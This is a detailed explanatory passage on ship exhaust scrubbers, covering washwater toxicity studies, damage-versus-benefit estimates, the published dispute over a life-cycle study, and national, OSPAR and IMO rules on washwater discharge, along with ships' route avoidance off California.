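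The difference is clearer among the worst violations. The researchers give a ship a "red flag" when they are 99% confident that it is well over the limit. They gave 102 red flags in 2015–19, 14 of them to scrubber ships, and 20 from 2020 on, 16 of them to scrubber ships. Red flags for other ships fell from 88 to 4, even though the threshold for a flag was lower in the second period, while the number for scrubber ships hardly changed. The 2022 paper compares scrubber ships' share of violations with their share of the world fleet, which it puts at about 30%, although that figure seems to refer to the capacity of container ships. Scrubber ships are very unlikely to make up close to 80% of the ships passing Belgium, which is their share of the red flags from 2020 on.

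The carriage ban explains much of this. When a ship without a scrubber breaks the rules in the North Sea, it is usually burning fuel with 0.50% sulfur. A ship with a scrubber may legally carry fuel with several times as much sulfur, and if the scrubber stops working, all that sulfur goes into the air. The aircraft measured one ship with a scrubber at 2.35%, more than 20 times the local limit.

Van Roy and colleagues list several ways this can happen. A crew may turn the scrubber down or off to save the power its pumps use, or may ignore an alarm. Technicians calibrate the ship's own gas sensors only about once a year, so the readings can drift unnoticed. Some excess emissions are allowed, for example while a new scrubber is being set up or during a fault of less than an hour. Port inspectors have no effective way to check that the monitoring equipment on board works.

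Scrubber ships also emitted more nitrogen oxides, another group of harmful exhaust gases. They averaged 14.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 13.1 for other ships, and 7% of them exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit, compared with 2% of other ships. The researchers attribute this to the scrubbers. It could also reflect differences between the ships' engines, although the pattern held for both of the main engine classes.

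Some of the sulfur problem may be temporary. The 2022 paper suggests that crews were still learning to use the equipment, and notes that ships from two companies, Stena Line and Bore, had violations at first but later reached compliance rates of up to 100%. The readings also indicate only alleged violations, because Belgian authorities need a fuel sample taken in port to prove one.

The extra sulfur dioxide stayed in the air, so it doesn't count as displacement. It does mean scrubbers removed less harm than the equivalence rule assumes, which lowers the denominator of the displacement ratio. The effect on the average is small. Compared with burning 3.50% fuel untreated, an average of 0.100% is a cut of about 97%, and the other ships' 0.075% is a cut of about 98%.

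## What scrubbers discharge into the sea and whether total harm fell

Besides acid and sulfate, washwater contains metals, nitrogen compounds and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs). PAHs are molecules made of joined carbon rings. They occur in oil and form when fuel burns incompletely, and some cause cancer.

*Severe Toxic Effects on Pelagic Copepods from Maritime Exhaust Gas Scrubber Effluents* (Thor, Granberg and colleagues, 2021) analysed washwater from three ships in the North Sea. The seawater values in the table come from the intake of the first closed-loop ship.

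| | Seawater | Open-loop | Closed-loop, ship 1 | Closed-loop, ship 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH | 7.9 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Sulfur (mg/litre) | 1,100 | 1,200 | 19,000 | 22,000 |
| Vanadium (µg/litre) | 3.7 | 84 | 9,800 | 13,000 |
| Nickel (µg/litre) | 0.6 | 32 | 830 | 4,400 |
| Zinc (µg/litre) | 6 | 82 | under 70 | 46 |
| 16 standard PAHs (µg/litre) | almost none | 11 | 22 | 16 |

The open-loop water was about as acidic as orange juice. It had over 20 times as much vanadium as the seawater and about 50 times as much nickel, but only 9% more sulfur. Both metals come mainly from the heavy fuel oil. The closed-loop water was far more concentrated, but ships discharge much less of it.

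Washwater varies a lot from ship to ship. Stathatou, Petrunia and colleagues sampled open-loop washwater from one bulk carrier off China for *Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels* (2025). They never found more than 0.31 micrograms of PAHs per litre, about a thirty-fifth of the concentration in the North Sea sample.

### What the IMO limits leave out

The IMO's guidelines set four limits for washwater:

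- Acidity. When the ship is stationary, the pH four metres from the outlet must be at least 6.5.
- Turbidity, or cloudiness, which gives a rough idea of how much soot the water carries. It may exceed that of the intake water by up to 25 units.
- Nitrates, which feed algae. The water may contain the equivalent of 12% of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, or 60 milligrams per litre, whichever is greater.
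- PAHs. The water may contain up to 50 micrograms per litre more than the intake water, counted as "phenanthrene equivalents" (phenanthrene is a common PAH).

The PAH limit and the 60-milligram nitrate limit are set for a flow of 45 tonnes of water per megawatt-hour and become stricter at higher flows, so a ship cannot meet them just by pumping more water. The guidelines set no limits for metals, oil or benzene.

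The open-loop sample from Thor and colleagues seems to have been within all four limits. It had 11 micrograms of PAHs per litre, very little nitrate and a turbidity of 2.5 units. Its acidity was probably acceptable too, because Stathatou and colleagues cite evidence that a pH above 3 at the outlet is enough to meet the limit four metres away. Yet the sample raised death rates among small crustaceans when it made up only 1% of their water.

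The PAH limit is also a crude measure. Laboratories usually test for 16 PAHs listed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The list leaves out alkylated PAHs, which have the same rings with extra carbon groups attached. In one closed-loop sample, Thor and colleagues found 110 micrograms per litre of alkylated naphthalenes and phenanthrenes alone, five times the total for the 16 standard PAHs. Alkylated PAHs also build up in animals faster than the plain forms because they dissolve more easily in fat.

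It is uncertain whether alkylated PAHs explain the toxicity. In an earlier experiment, one of them, dimethylnaphthalene, killed half the larvae of another small crustacean at 771 micrograms per litre, but the undiluted washwater contained only 30. Apart from possibly vanadium, no substance that Thor and colleagues measured was concentrated enough to explain the deaths by itself. The cause may be a combination of substances, or something nobody tested for. If so, adding substances to the IMO's list might not be enough, and regulators would have to test whole washwater on living organisms.

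Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, also judged the current discharge criteria inadequate and proposed local or regional bans. Its *Environmental Impacts of Discharge Water* (2023) rated open-loop samples from practically non-toxic to considerably toxic, and closed-loop samples as extremely toxic.

### How much washwater ships discharge

Osipova and colleagues estimated that ships with scrubbers would discharge at least 10 billion tonnes of washwater a year. They used ship movements from before the pandemic to estimate how much energy the engines produced on ships that would have scrubbers by the end of 2020. They then multiplied that energy by an assumed discharge rate, which was 45 tonnes per megawatt-hour for open-loop scrubbers.

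The true figure is probably higher. *Valuating environmental impacts from ship emissions* (Ytreberg, Åström and Fridell, 2021) reports an average discharge of 90 cubic metres per megawatt-hour for open-loop scrubbers, based on 34 measurements on board ships. A cubic metre of seawater weighs about a tonne, so this would double the estimate. The number of ships with scrubbers has also grown since 2020.

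Volume is a poor measure of pollution, though. If a scrubber uses twice as much water to clean the same exhaust, the pollutants in the water are half as concentrated. Ten billion tonnes would be negligible if it mixed through the whole ocean, but ships release it along busy routes and in harbours. In the Baltic, ships with scrubbers account for up to 8.5% of the total input of some PAHs.

### Experiments on copepods and sea urchins

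Copepods are tiny crustaceans that make up as much as 80% of the world's animal plankton by mass, and many young fish feed on them. Thor and colleagues caught copepods of the species *Calanus helgolandicus* in a Swedish fjord. They put eight juveniles in each bottle of seawater, varied the amount of washwater between bottles, and changed the water every day or two for up to two weeks.

In clean seawater, none of the copepods died and 86% grew to the next stage of development. That share fell to 44% in seawater with 5% open-loop washwater and to 4% with 10%. Closed-loop washwater was much more toxic, with 36% of copepods reaching the next stage at a concentration of 0.1% and 3% at 0.5%. Death rates rose even at the lowest concentrations tested at this stage of life, 1% for open-loop water and 0.1% for closed-loop water. Acidity probably did not cause these effects, since the pH in the bottles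 stayed above 8 at the concentrations where they first appeared.

Few copepods are likely to be exposed to concentrations that high for long. Even in a model where every ship that could profit from a scrubber had one, the highest concentration of open-loop discharge in German waters was 0.2%, a fifth of the lowest dose in the open-loop experiment. The lowest dose still had an effect, so the experiment can't show whether 0.2% is safe.

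Sea urchins are much more sensitive. In *Impact assessment of ship scrubber effluents reveals adverse effects*, Lunde Hermansson, Nylund and colleagues reviewed all the experiments they could find on whole washwater. The most sensitive species was the green sea urchin, whose early development suffered at a washwater concentration of 0.0001%, or one part in a million, which was again the lowest dose tested.

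The review combined results for 14 species and estimated that a concentration of 0.0003% would affect 5% of species. The uncertainty is very wide, from 0.00001% to 0.009%.

For comparison, the review considers a ship with a 23-megawatt engine running at 70% of full power, with a scrubber that uses 90 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour. The ship discharges about 72 cubic metres of scrubber water in the three minutes it takes to travel a kilometre. If this mixes into a wake 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, its concentration is about 0.007%, about 24 times the level estimated to affect 5% of species.

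This result depends heavily on how one measures toxicity. The 0.0003% figure comes mostly from the highest dose with no detectable effect in each experiment, or from the lowest dose tested if that dose had an effect. The reviewers also tried the dose that affects 10% of the animals. This raised the threshold more than 200-fold, to 0.07%, which is ten times the concentration in the wake. They preferred the lower threshold because it used more of the data and was more cautious. They also noted that six species had shown effects below 0.07%.

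Exposure time also matters, because the experiments lasted hours or days, while the washwater in a single ship's wake keeps diluting. Stathatou and colleagues expect it to be diluted tens to hundreds of thousands of times within minutes, to a concentration between 0.01% and 0.0001%. But on a busy route, the next ship may arrive before the last one's washwater has dispersed.

The reviewers rated none of the experiments as fully reliable and 29 as reliable with some reservations. They left out the industry-funded tests because of missing information or problems with the method. In one, the testers had filtered the washwater and adjusted its acidity before testing it.

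### What shipowners gained and what the Baltic lost

By the end of 2022, about 51% of the ships that had fitted scrubbers since 2014 had recovered the cost. This estimate is based on the tracked voyages of 3,818 ships, fuel prices, and typical costs of buying and running a scrubber. The ships that had broken even were €7.6 billion ahead and the others were €2.9 billion short, so together they had gained €4.7 billion (in 2019 euros).

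Many of the ships that had not yet recovered the cost of their scrubbers had bought them recently. Among 1,835 ships that installed open-loop scrubbers around the start of the 2020 cap, half could expect to break even within two and a half years. Under favourable assumptions about costs and fuel prices, all but 47 of these ships had broken even by the end of 2022. Under unfavourable assumptions, only 89 had.

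Ships have discharged 3.2 billion cubic metres of open-loop washwater into the Baltic since 2015, 80% of it since 2019. The damage to marine life from washwater in 2014–2022 is estimated at more than €680 million.

That estimate first uses standard factors to convert nine metals and ten PAHs into a common unit of toxicity, kilograms of 1,4-dichlorobenzene (an ingredient of mothballs). It then prices each kilogram at about €1, which gives about €0.21 of damage per cubic metre of open-loop washwater. According to Ytreberg and colleagues, the price per kilogram comes from a survey about tributyltin, a very toxic chemical once common in ship paint. Swedish households were willing to pay an average of $108 a year to keep paint flakes containing it out of the sea. Economists divided the national total by the amount of tributyltin released, and then by its toxicity factor.

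So the €680 million rests on one survey about a different chemical. It also leaves out acid, nitrates and every substance not among the 19, including the alkylated PAHs, so it is more likely too low than too high. But scrubbers are far from the largest source of toxic pollution from Baltic ships. Ytreberg and colleagues estimated the damage from washwater at €32 million in 2018, and from antifouling paint, which releases copper to keep hulls clean, at €545 million. By 2020, annual damage from washwater had reached about €210 million.

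Shipowners saved more than €1.7 billion on fuel in the Baltic over the same period, not counting the cost of the scrubbers. The estimated damage is about 40% of those savings.

### Did total harm fall compared with untreated exhaust?

The prices in Ytreberg and colleagues make it possible to estimate a displacement ratio for the Baltic, by comparing a ship that has a scrubber with the same ship burning the same heavy fuel oil without one. For each megawatt-hour of energy:

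damage added to the sea = 90 m³ × 0.23 kg of toxicity per m³ × €0.94 per kg ≈ €19

sulfur dioxide removed from the air = 200 kg of fuel × 2.6% sulfur × 2 × 97% ≈ 10 kg

The 2 is there because sulfur dioxide weighs twice as much as the sulfur in it. Ytreberg and colleagues value the health damage from a kilogram of sulfur dioxide at about €5 counting years of life lost, or €15 counting deaths. The first figure is lower because air pollution mostly kills people who are old or ill. The scrubber therefore prevents €50 or €150 of health damage, and the displacement ratio is about 0.4 or 0.13.

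On these figures, total harm fell, but the calculation is rough and errs in both directions. Without a scrubber, some of the metals and PAHs would have left through the funnel and settled on the sea anyway, so the scrubber did not add all of the €19. But the €19 also leaves out acid and untested substances. The scrubber would do more harm than it prevents if the washwater were more than 2.6 times as damaging as estimated, using the lower value for health, or more than about 8 times, using the higher one. A factor of 2.6 is quite possible, because tests on whole washwater tend to find much more toxicity than expected from the measured substances.

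### Do scrubbers do more harm than low-sulfur fuel?

Ships could have met the cap by switching fuel, so it also matters whether scrubbers are worse than switching. Stathatou and colleagues compared the options on the *Hedwig Oldendorff*, a bulk carrier, during a six-day voyage from Taicang to Hong Kong. The ship burned three fuels in turn: heavy fuel oil with the scrubber running, fuel with 0.5% sulfur, and marine gas oil with 0.1%. The researchers measured the exhaust and tested the washwater for more than 60 properties. To complete a life-cycle assessment, they added the pollution from producing the fuels and the scrubber.

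Heavy fuel oil with a scrubber was as good as or better than the low-sulfur fuels in most of the ten categories. Its life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions were 5% lower than those of marine gas oil and 8% lower than those of 0.5% fuel, mainly because heavy fuel oil needs less refining. Its fine-particle impact was about 10% lower than that of 0.5% fuel but 24% higher than that of gas oil. Its impact was about six times as high for marine eutrophication (algae overgrowth caused by nutrients) and three times as high for marine toxicity.

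The researchers argued that these two marine results could not show that scrubbers were worse. They concluded that, on large ships in the open sea, a scrubber with extra equipment to remove particles could be considered equal to gas oil.

MIT News' *Study*, the university's announcement of the research, went further and called scrubbers the least harmful option in nearly all ten categories. It also disclosed that the shipowner, Oldendorff Carriers, paid for part of the study. Oldendorff's managing director, a co-author, said "commonly held fears and assumptions are now put to rest".

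In *Correspondence on “Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels”*, Kanchiralla, Lunde Hermansson and Pfeiffer (2026) replied that the study had dismissed the two categories most relevant to the sea. Stathatou and colleagues had explained the high marine results partly by saying that a moving ship's washwater dilutes quickly. They showed that all three fuels have similar marine impacts if the washwater's impact is divided by ten to account for an assumed tenfold dilution.

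Dividing by ten is hard to justify because the standard toxicity factors come from models that already account for each kilogram of pollutant mixing through a large body of seawater, so the division counts dilution twice. Kanchiralla and colleagues note that the same logic would let a ship discount its carbon dioxide because the atmosphere dilutes it. Stathatou, Petrunia and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttal to Correspondence on “Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels”*, answer that carbon dioxide does the same harm however far it spreads, whereas toxicity depends on the local concentration. This is a fair answer to the comparison and suggests that the standard factors suit moving ships badly, but it doesn't show that the correct impact is a tenth as large.

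The critics also question heavy fuel oil's small climate advantage over gas oil. The ship itself emitted about the same carbon dioxide with either fuel, so the advantage comes from the refining data. Stathatou and colleagues estimated that producing heavy fuel oil emits 24% less than producing gas oil, but the critics cite a source that puts the gap at about 6%. That would shrink the life-cycle advantage from 5% to roughly 1%. The scrubber's pumps, which the critics say use about 2% of the ship's energy, would then cancel the remaining advantage. Stathatou and colleagues defend their database as the best available and say their measurements already include the pumps. However, they report results per unit of energy going into the engines, so the results don't show the extra energy needed to make the same journey.

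### The supposed 35-fold error

The most serious charge in the letter is that a mistake with units made the washwater look far less toxic than it was. Kanchiralla and colleagues took a toxicity of 0.07 grams per megajoule of fuel energy from the study. The engine needed 7.8 megajoules for each kilowatt-hour, or 7,800 for each megawatt-hour, and the scrubber discharged 68 cubic metres of water per megawatt-hour. So:

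0.07 g × 7,800 ÷ 68 ≈ 8 g per cubic metre

They compared this with an earlier estimate of 0.23 grams and found the washwater to be about 35 times as toxic as previously thought. At that toxicity, they wrote, the damage from washwater in the Baltic in 2018 would be €1,100 million instead of €32 million. That would raise the displacement ratio calculated above from 0.4 to more than 13.

The charge is wrong, for two reasons that Stathatou and colleagues give in their rebuttal. The 0.07 is the figure after the illustrative tenfold dilution, and the measured value was 0.7. And the earlier estimate was 0.23 kilograms, which is 230 grams. The paper by Ytreberg and colleagues confirms this, and Ytreberg is one of the people who signed the letter. The corrected calculation is:

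0.7 g × 7,800 ÷ 68 ≈ 80 g per cubic metre, or 0.08 kg

The washwater from this ship was about a third as toxic as the earlier average. The study gives some concentrations in micrometres instead of micrograms per litre, a typing error that did not affect the results.

### What the two sides disagree about

More sampling could settle the factual part of the dispute. The 0.08 kilograms comes from one ship on one voyage, while the earlier 0.23 is based on 56 samples of open-loop washwater. Nobody measured alkylated PAHs on the *Hedwig Oldendorff*. Stathatou and colleagues think high levels are unlikely because related compounds were scarce, but Kanchiralla and colleagues think the unmeasured compounds make the true toxicity higher.

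Most pollutant concentrations in the ship's discharge were well below the limits for factories. The study's comparison with those limits is weaker evidence than it looks, because an open-loop scrubber uses so much water that low concentrations can still add up to a large amount of pollution.

The rest is about values, mainly how much damage to the sea is acceptable in return for cleaner air. The life-cycle study doesn't weight its ten categories, so counting the seven in which scrubbers do as well treats a small advantage in one category as equal to a sixfold disadvantage in another.

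Putting prices on the damage shows how the different harms are weighted. The table applies the Baltic prices from Ytreberg and colleagues to the sulfur dioxide and fine particles that Stathatou and colleagues measured on board. It also includes the toxicity of the washwater. Positive numbers mean the scrubber does more damage than the other fuel.

| Extra damage from the scrubber, € per megawatt-hour | Counting years of life lost | Counting deaths |
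|---|---|---|
| Compared with 0.5% fuel, this ship's washwater | about 0 | −8 |
| Compared with 0.5% fuel, average washwater | 15 | 7 |
| Compared with gas oil, this ship's washwater | 10 | 20 |
| Compared with gas oil, average washwater | 24 | 35 |

Gas oil does less damage than the scrubber in every case, because it emits about as little sulfur and far fewer particles. Compared with 0.5% sulfur fuel, the scrubber does about as much damage or less with this ship's washwater, depending on the method used to value health, but more damage with average washwater under both methods.

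These sums leave out refineries, which would favor the scrubber, and acid and untested substances, which would count against it. They also leave out nitrogen oxides, on which the evidence conflicts. This ship emitted less with the scrubber than with 0.5% fuel, but measurements from the Belgian aircraft showed higher emissions from scrubber ships. Far from land, both the health benefits and the marine damage would probably be smaller, and the balance between them could differ.

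There is less disagreement about harbours. Stathatou and colleagues limit their conclusion to the open sea and accept that pollutants may build up in ports and other confined waters, where many washwater bans apply.

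## Bans on scrubber washwater and what ships do in response

Most washwater bans cover harbours and coastal waters, partly because governments have little legal power to act alone further out. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which limits that power, also contains the clearest legal objection to scrubbers.

### The duty not to transform pollution

Article 195 in Part XII of the United Nations convention, *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment*, requires states acting against marine pollution not to "transform one type of pollution into another" or to transfer damage or hazards, directly or indirectly, from one area to another. The complaint against scrubbers is based on the first duty. The second could count against a washwater ban if the ban only leads ships to discharge elsewhere.

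In *EGCS and UNCLOS* (2022), FOEI, Greenpeace International, WWF, Pacific Environment, CSC and Inuit Circumpolar Council argued to the IMO against scrubbers, officially called exhaust gas cleaning systems (EGCS). They acknowledged that the sulfur cap and the rule allowing equivalents do not necessarily conflict with UNCLOS, but argued that accepting scrubbers as an equivalent does, because pollution from the exhaust then enters the sea. They asked the IMO to stop accepting scrubbers and, until it did, to encourage governments to ban discharge in their own waters.

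One possible weakness in the campaigners' argument is that Article 195 applies to measures against marine pollution, while the cap is mainly a measure against air pollution. But Article 212 covers pollution that reaches the sea through the air, so a rule on ships' exhaust can be both. The campaigners could also cite IMO's guidelines on assessing the risks of washwater, *MEPC.1/Circ.899*, which define "emissions" to include releases into "the atmosphere or sea". Under a literal reading, moving a regulated substance from the exhaust to the water does not reduce emissions. A shipowner could answer that the definition covers only substances controlled by the air-pollution annex, and that the sulfate in washwater is no longer a sulfur oxide.

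### What GESAMP told the IMO

GESAMP, the Joint Group of Experts on the Scientific Aspects of Marine Environmental Protection, advises the IMO and other UN bodies. According to the campaigner Kendra Ulrich, GESAMP told the IMO that scrubbers might violate the UNCLOS rule against converting one type of pollution into another. But the IMO's member states decide what to do with GESAMP's advice.

In July 2009, the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee was finishing its scrubber guidelines and had GESAMP's comments on the washwater limits. According to the IMO's report of the meeting, the Cook Islands and Saudi Arabia objected to using those comments to restrict equipment that complied with the equivalence rule. The committee told its technical group to draw on the comments anyway. It adopted the guidelines at the same session but agreed that the washwater limits "should be revised in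 the future as more data become available". Flag states could keep approving scrubbers in the meantime.

Ten years later, the data were still inadequate for even a preliminary risk assessment. Linders, Adams and colleagues (2019) reached this conclusion in *Exhaust Gas Cleaning Systems*, after the committee asked GESAMP to review the evidence. They knew reasonably well which chemicals washwater contains, but found flaws in how it had been sampled and analysed. They also lacked toxicity data, especially for PAHs and for pollutants that settle in sediment. They recommended that GESAMP or another body do a proper risk assessment.

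That conclusion satisfied neither side. IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, says some governments have imposed restrictions as a precaution because the question remains unanswered.

### From port bans to more than 45 countries

Under UNCLOS, a coastal state's power over foreign ships shrinks with distance from the shore. It can set conditions for entering its ports and internal waters. In its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km), it can make pollution rules but must not hamper ships peacefully passing through. In its exclusive economic zone, its rules must generally follow international ones. To set stricter rules for a particular area of that zone, it must send the IMO scientific evidence and wait up to 12 months for a decision.

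Many of the early restrictions applied only to ports. Dublin and Cork issued theirs in 2018, and Singapore's took effect in January 2020. A ship insurer's list, reported in Manifold Times' *Gard updates list of ports with restrictions to scrubber washwater discharge* (2020), also includes the Suez and Panama canals and China's coastal control areas. Argentina's ban took effect in August 2020, but the authorities suspended it less than two months later.

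By June 2020, 16 countries had banned scrubber washwater discharge in their ports or territorial seas. The ICCT estimated that these bans would prevent about 421 million tonnes of discharge a year, about 4% of the potential total, according to a trade-press summary, Offshore Energy's *ICCT*. About 80% of discharge took place within 200 nautical miles of shore, so coastal states could prevent far more by agreeing on a common rule for those waters.

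Several newer bans cover whole territorial seas or groups of countries:

| Where | Waters covered | Open-loop ban | Closed-loop ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Sweden and Finland | Territorial waters | July 2025 | July 2029 |
| OSPAR members | Ports and internal waters | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Spain | Ports, internal waters and designated anchorages | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Greenland (planned) | Ports, internal and territorial waters | July 2027 | July 2029 |

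OSPAR is the convention through which 15 governments and the European Union protect the north-east Atlantic. Its Decision 2025/01 sets minimum rules, and members may go further. They may also delay applying them by three years, according to DNV's *Ban on discharge of water from open loop EGCSS in coastal waters*. The Netherlands seems to be using the full delay for open-loop scrubbers. Transport Online's *Nederland gaat lozen scrubberwaswater door zeeschepen in havens vanaf 1 juli 2030* (2026) reports that Dutch authorities will enforce their ban from July 2030. OSPAR recommends, but does not require, extending the ban to territorial waters.

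Spain's Royal Decree 1006/2026 bans discharge from every type of scrubber two years before OSPAR requires it and also covers Mediterranean ports, which are outside OSPAR's area. It replaces separate local rules in ports such as Algeciras, Barcelona and Valencia. The government expects a uniform ban to simplify inspections, as Ship & Bunker's *Spain to Ban Discharges from All Scrubber Types from July 2027* (2026) reports.

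In November 2026 the city council of Portland, Maine, also voted 8–0 to ban cruise ships from discharging scrubber water at city-owned piers. Campaigners estimate that the ban could keep 32 million gallons, or about 120,000 tonnes, out of Casco Bay each season. *Portland draws a line in the sand on cruise ship pollution* (Millstein, 2026) reports that the official responsible for enforcement was unclear about how the city would identify ships with open-loop scrubbers. The city's attorney also expects new federal discharge standards to override the ban.

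ABS, a US company that certifies ships, reports in its *News Brief PPR 13* (2026) that more than 45 countries have national restrictions. Such totals combine very different rules. In Britannia P&I's *List of jurisdictions restricting or banning scrubber wash water discharges* (2025), Norway's entry covers only two fjord areas, and Brazil's covers only the terminals of one mining company. Australia is listed as "restricted", although it accepts every type of scrubber that follows the IMO's guidelines.

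Some bans also exempt ships that are only passing through. Malaysia bans open-loop discharge within 12 nautical miles of land but exempts ships that use the Malacca Strait without calling at a Malaysian port. Singapore has a similar exemption. The strait lies on one of the three routes or regions where the ICCT expected the most discharge.

### Why the IMO has no common rule

The IMO began reviewing washwater rules in 2019. According to *Scrubber washwater to be investigated* (2019), by the shipping industry association BIMCO, several delegations worried that ships with scrubbers were getting better treatment than ships using low-sulfur fuel. The IMO committee passed the question to its Sub-Committee on Pollution Prevention and Response (PPR).

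Delegations then disagreed about emission factors, the figures for how much of each pollutant a scrubber discharges per unit of energy. ICS and CLIA's *Unified and representative emission factors for use in the environmental risk assessment* (2024) recounts that some wanted to use existing figures from Sweden, Canada and GESAMP, while others wanted more data first. IBIA's *IMO approves guidelines for scrubber discharge risk and impact assessment* (2022) reports that the IMO approved its risk-assessment guidelines without the proposed list of factors, which left governments without agreed figures to use in the assessments.

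IMO's *Sub-Committee on Pollution Prevention and Response (PPR 12)* (2025) describes a total ban on scrubbers as outside the scope of the sub-committee's work, which covers only limits and restrictions on discharge.

At the February 2026 session, PPR 13, delegates discussed a narrower proposal that would have let coastal states ask for discharge restrictions in Particularly Sensitive Sea Areas. The IMO has recognised these areas, which include the Great Barrier Reef and most of the Baltic, as vulnerable to shipping. The ICCT expected ships to discharge 665 million tonnes of washwater a year in them, nearly half of it in the Baltic. That is less than 7% of the global total, so even restrictions in all of these areas would not have applied to most discharge.

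The proposal still failed to win agreement. Some delegations wanted a common rule because national bans were multiplying. Others said there was too little peer-reviewed evidence of harm, or that the proposal conflicted with UNCLOS and the existing rules for sensitive areas. The industry bodies ICS, BIMCO and CLIA make the legal objection in *Comments on document PPR 13/7/2* (2026), but support evidence-based global rules. Liberia, which runs one of the largest ship registries, also warned against using sensitive areas as a general way to regulate discharge, according to LISCR's *IMO PPR 13 Meeting Summary* (2026).

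The sub-committee settled for suggesting that countries consider whether to include a washwater restriction when they apply for a new sensitive area. It invited new proposals for its next session, in spring 2027. As of November 2026, scrubbers were still an accepted way to meet the sulfur limits.

Several delegations preferred to wait for GESAMP, which has a new team working on scrubbers. The team's task is to propose a standard method for calculating emission factors. Better factors would show how much pollution ships discharge. But the main reason delegations give for waiting is uncertainty about how much damage that pollution does, which better factors would not resolve.

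### Where the discharge goes

In waters where washwater discharge is banned, a ship with a scrubber can switch to low-sulfur fuel or hold its washwater on board. It can also change its route to spend less time there. Its choice depends largely on the type of scrubber it has, and affects how much pollution moves elsewhere.

An open-loop scrubber uses far too much water for a ship to store. If a ship's generators average 1 megawatt during a day in port, an open-loop scrubber would produce about 1,080 tonnes of washwater at the ICCT's assumed rates, while a closed-loop one would produce 2.4 tonnes. A ship with only an open-loop scrubber therefore has to burn low-sulfur fuel in a port that bans discharge. It produces no washwater there, so the ban prevents that discharge rather than moving it elsewhere. The ship may discharge right up to the boundary of the banned area, but it was already doing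 so before the ban.

This applies to most ships with scrubbers. Of the 3,628 in the ICCT study, 85% had open-loop systems, 14% had hybr
id systems and 1% had closed-loop systems.

Unlike open-loop ships, hybrid and closed-loop ships can store their concentrated bleed-off and release it later, and some authorities suggest they do. Bermuda's policy is for ships to keep washwater on board until they leave its waters. New Zealand's voluntary guidance recommends disposing of stored effluent at a port, but it also lists discharging open-loop washwater outside territorial waters as an option.

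Measurements by Thor and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much pollution a hybrid could move this way. At the same assumed flow rates, their closed-loop samples contained about 30% as much vanadium per unit of energy as the open-loop sample added to the sea. The share was 6% to 31% for nickel and below 1% for the standard PAHs. So a hybrid that switches to closed-loop mode in port and empties its tank offshore moves roughly a third of the vanadium but hardly any of the PAHs. Much of the rest should end up in sludge for disposal on land. The samples came from different ships, so these percentages could easily be off by a large factor.

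A ban on a whole territorial sea also gives ships a reason to go around it. If the cost of time is ignored, a detour saves money when:

distance outside ÷ distance inside < price of low-sulfur fuel ÷ price of high-sulfur fuel

In late 2026, 0.50% sulfur fuel cost roughly 1.2 times as much as high-sulfur fuel, and marine gas oil cost about twice as much. A detour around a ban could therefore be up to about 20% longer than the stretch it replaced without raising the fuel bill, or up to about twice as long in an emission control area, where the ship would otherwise burn gas oil. But extra days at sea are expensive, and many routes offer few alternatives.

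A ship calling at a port inside the boundary has to cross it anyway. Travelling 12 nautical miles in and 12 out at 15 knots takes about 1.6 hours, and a ship that burns 100 tonnes of fuel a day would use less than 7 tonnes in that time. Even if gas oil costs about $750 a tonne more than high-sulfur fuel, the crossing adds only about $5,000 to the fuel bill.

Owners could also send ships with scrubbers to places without bans and use ships without scrubbers where bans apply. This would resemble what Gibson found among American factories, where companies increased pollution at their unregulated plants.

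The ICCT calculated its 4% from 2019 ship traffic, so the figure cannot show whether any of this happened. Testing this would take ship tracks from before and after a ban, and records of the fuel each ship was burning. Spain's decree should produce some of these records, because it will require scrubber ships to notify the authorities before they arrive and let inspectors check logs of fuel changes and scrubber use.

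### How ships avoided California's clean-fuel zone

Since July 2009, California has required ships within 24 nautical miles of its coast to burn cleaner distillate fuel. The state does not accept scrubbers as an alternative, so ships cannot comply by moving pollution from the air to the water. Ship tracks show that some pollution moved to another place instead.

Moore, Redfern and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Ship Traffic Variability off California*, tracked ships at least 80 metres long from 2008 to 2015, using their broadcast position signals. Before the clean-fuel rule, ships heading for Los Angeles and Long Beach commonly used the Santa Barbara Channel, close to the mainland. Afterwards, many took a longer route outside the zone and sped up, presumably to save time. Clean fuel cost about 40–53% more than ordinary ship fuel when the rule began, so even quite a long detour could lower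 a ship's fuel bill.

More than half of the ocean-going ships serving the two ports were avoiding the usual lanes, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted in SEJ's *California Air Board Expands Clean-Fuel Shipping Zone*. The US Navy complained that the ships were crossing its test range. In response, California redrew the zone in December 2011 to include waters around the Channel Islands, which made the detour less attractive, and to exclude the ends of the usual lanes to draw ships back.

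The economists Rick Klotz and Julia Berazneva estimated the cost of the detours. According to Colgate University, where Klotz teaches, changes in ships' behaviour eliminated about $77 million of roughly $1 billion in potential net benefits during the 29 months the original boundary was in place. Net benefits are the reduction in pollution damage minus the extra cost of fuel.

They also found that each dollar ships saved by burning dirtier fuel caused $2.60 of pollution damage. If that held on average, the fuel savings and extra damage were:

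fuel savings = $77 million ÷ (2.6 − 1) ≈ $48 million

extra damage = $48 million × 2.6 ≈ $125 million

The net figure already subtracts fuel costs, so the rule could have reduced damage by more than $1 billion. The displacement ratio was therefore at most about 0.13.

That is surprisingly low if more than half of the ships changed their routes. But ships still had to burn clean fuel on the final approach to port, near many people. They emitted the dirtier exhaust further out, although the wind carried some of it ashore. Most of the avoidance was also legal, since inspectors found violations on only about 5% of ships, and many of those were minor.

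Not every response increased pollution. In many areas, large freight ships slowed down by 3–6 knots between 2008 and 2015. Moore and colleagues link when and where they slowed down mainly to the clean-fuel rules, because going slower made expensive fuel last longer.

California is a useful comparison for bans that cover a whole territorial sea, since a ship with a scrubber has a similar reason to stay outside. The comparison works poorly for port bans, which a ship with cargo to deliver cannot avoid. The damage from displaced washwater could also be quite different. Deep, open water dilutes a discharge faster than a harbour does, but a ship that skirts a protected coast may pass through another sensitive area.

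### The shipowners' objections

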